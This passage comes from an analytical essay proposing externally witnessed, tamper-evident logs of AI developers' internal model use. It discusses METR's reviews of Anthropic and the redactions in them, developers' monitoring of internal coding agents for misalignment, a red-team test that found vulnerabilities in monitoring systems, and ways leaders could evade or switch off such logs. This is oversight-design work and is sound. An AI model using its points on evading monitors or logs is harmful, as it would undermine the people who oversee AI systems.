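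The EU code requires signatories to "protect against insider threats" and to describe their security measures to the European AI Office. A signatory with a tamper-evident log would presumably include it in that description, but the provisions that Delaney and colleagues cite don't require such a log. The EU's AI Act does require automatic logging, as Jing notes, but for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants.

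### What developers have published

Developers have said more about how they monitor internal use than about how they protect the resulting records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on monitoring internal usage, with headings on automated review after the event, tests of that review, and measures that block actions, such as isolating models from other systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has described how it monitors internal coding agents for signs of misalignment.

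They also report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Developers could commission a similar test of their logs, in which the tester gets an administrator's password and tries to remove a record without anyone noticing.

A search found no public account of how any developer protects these logs from its own administrators, though it may have missed a mention in a long document such as Anthropic's risk report. Developers may have good protections that they haven't described, but outsiders can't tell a careful company from one whose log administrator can delete anything.

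### What METR depends on

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show how much outside reviewers rely on the company they are reviewing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

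The next review had much better access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including data on training compute and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

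METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the published version. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions other than what it notes.

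Anthropic shared a private version of its report with METR for a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares it with the public version and shows that the private one disclosed more. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that it was plausible the overall figure did exceed 2.

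METR could compare those texts because it had both. A reviewer usually has only the version of a company's usage records that the company supplies, and even an honest company can supply the wrong set by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company missed transcripts in July because it relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looked for the relevant files. If each transcript had been labeled by type of test and recorded in a log with outside checkpoints, METR could have checked Anthropic's list against the log.

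Cryptographic commitments could also make redactions less damaging to public trust. METR could publish one for each item that Anthropic withheld. A court or regulator that obtained the evidence in 2030 could then confirm that it was what METR had seen in 2026.

### Can today's leaders bind tomorrow's?

No rule described above requires a witnessed log, but a developer's leaders might still want one to restrain whoever runs the company after them. The argument builds on Forethought's point that safeguards with outside supporters are awkward to remove:

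1. A company's leaders can switch off its log.
2. If outside witnesses expect regular checkpoints, they will see that the log has stopped.
3. A visible switch-off costs leaders more than a secret one.
4. Leaders who adopt such a log early therefore constrain later leaders.

Leaders can switch a log off, but they may also be able to evade it while it runs. If the illustrative developer's leadership exempted ten executives, each of whom generates 2,000 records a day, the log would lose 20,000 records a day, or 0.2% of the total, and the witnesses would see nothing unusual. The argument works only if the developer also makes its models hard to use without creating a record, so that evading the log requires visibly interfering with it.

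Witnesses would notice within minutes if the log stopped, but they must also be free to tell people. If their contracts gave the company a veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's October review, the public might never learn that the log had stopped. The company should agree in advance that any witness may publish the time of the last checkpoint and say that the next one is late. It should also agree to run the old and new logs side by side during any change of software, so that leaders can't explain away a three-week gap as a migration.

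How much suspicion switching off the log would raise depends partly on how rare interruptions are. If the log fails every month, one more failure will not alarm anyone. Under the five-of-seven rule, with each witness online 99% of the time, fewer than 20 checkpoints a year would fail to get the five signatures they need on the first attempt. Most of those gaps would last a minute or two, so a longer one would stand out.

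The consequences of abandoning a log also depend on whether anyone can punish the company. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require a log, but Delaney and colleagues note that developers must comply with the plans they publish. A developer that included its witnessed log in its plan would therefore break the law by quietly abandoning it. Leaders could amend the plan first, but the public would see the change. None of this would deter leaders who expected to control the regulator soon or who had the government's backing.

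The conclusion holds best for records that already exist. If custodians have copies, later leaders can stop the log but can't erase what it has already recorded about them. To keep misconduct out of the log, they would have to wait until they had stopped it, when outsiders would already be suspicious. The log therefore seems to constrain opportunists much more than leaders who are ready for an open confrontation.

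The leaders who most need restraint are the least likely to adopt a log, so developers have good reason to adopt one early, before anyone has much to hide. Even a founder who trusts the current team may worry about a future chief executive, a hostile board or a colleague with administrator rights.

### Reasons to refuse

A complete log would be worth stealing because it would hold many answers from unreleased models. Thiergart and colleagues count models' outputs among a developer's critical assets, since a rival could use them to train an imitation. Encryption and short-lived keys reduce the danger, and developers already store large numbers of transcripts, so the added risk comes mainly from copies held outside the company.

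A developer could send the custodians checkpoints covering all its records, but full copies of only the riskiest ones. At 1,000 unfiltered queries a day, the custodians would hold about 7.3 GB a year instead of 73 TB. The leadership could still destroy the other records, but not secretly.

Courts can also order developers to keep logs and hand them over. In May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, federal magistrate judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The requirement to keep new logs ended that September, but the court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

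That order concerned customers, but staff queries could be more damaging. A copyright plaintiff would want to see, for example, an engineer's query asking a model whether a dataset contained pirated books. Refusing to keep a log protects a company only partly, because a court can order it to start preserving data, as OpenAI found. Still, a plaintiff can't obtain records that were never made, and a company's lawyers will probably press this objection hardest.

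Encrypted records still carry legal risk, because a court can order the company to decrypt them and may be able to compel the escrow holders as well. A lawsuit could also force the holders to stop erasing old keys on schedule. Keeping routine queries for a short time and only risky ones for longer would limit the risk. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing. Lawmakers could go further and restrict the use of safety logs in unrelated lawsuits.

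Logging should add little delay to routine work if the strictest rules apply only to the riskiest models, though some researchers will object that it slows them down. Its effect on staff behavior is harder to estimate. Staff who know that someone may read their questions might ask fewer of them, including questions about safety problems at the company. Strict limits on opening records would help, but some of this reluctance would probably remain. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether close monitoring of staff is feasible under privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois.

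The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a log could make people trust a company too much. A developer could advertise a "tamper-evident" log whose only witness is its own subsidiary, or one that covers only a single cluster, and a regulator might then relax other checks. Beshane warns that logging can support oversight but doesn't satisfy a company's oversight duties by itself. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that developers may treat any published standard as the most they need to do.

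Brundage and colleagues suggest, as a partial remedy for audits in general, that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse when an assumption no longer holds. For a log, the auditor's statement could list the accounts and clusters covered, the witnesses, and the share of accelerator-hours that remains unexplained. The statement would expire automatically if a checkpoint arrived too late or the unexplained share rose above an agreed limit.
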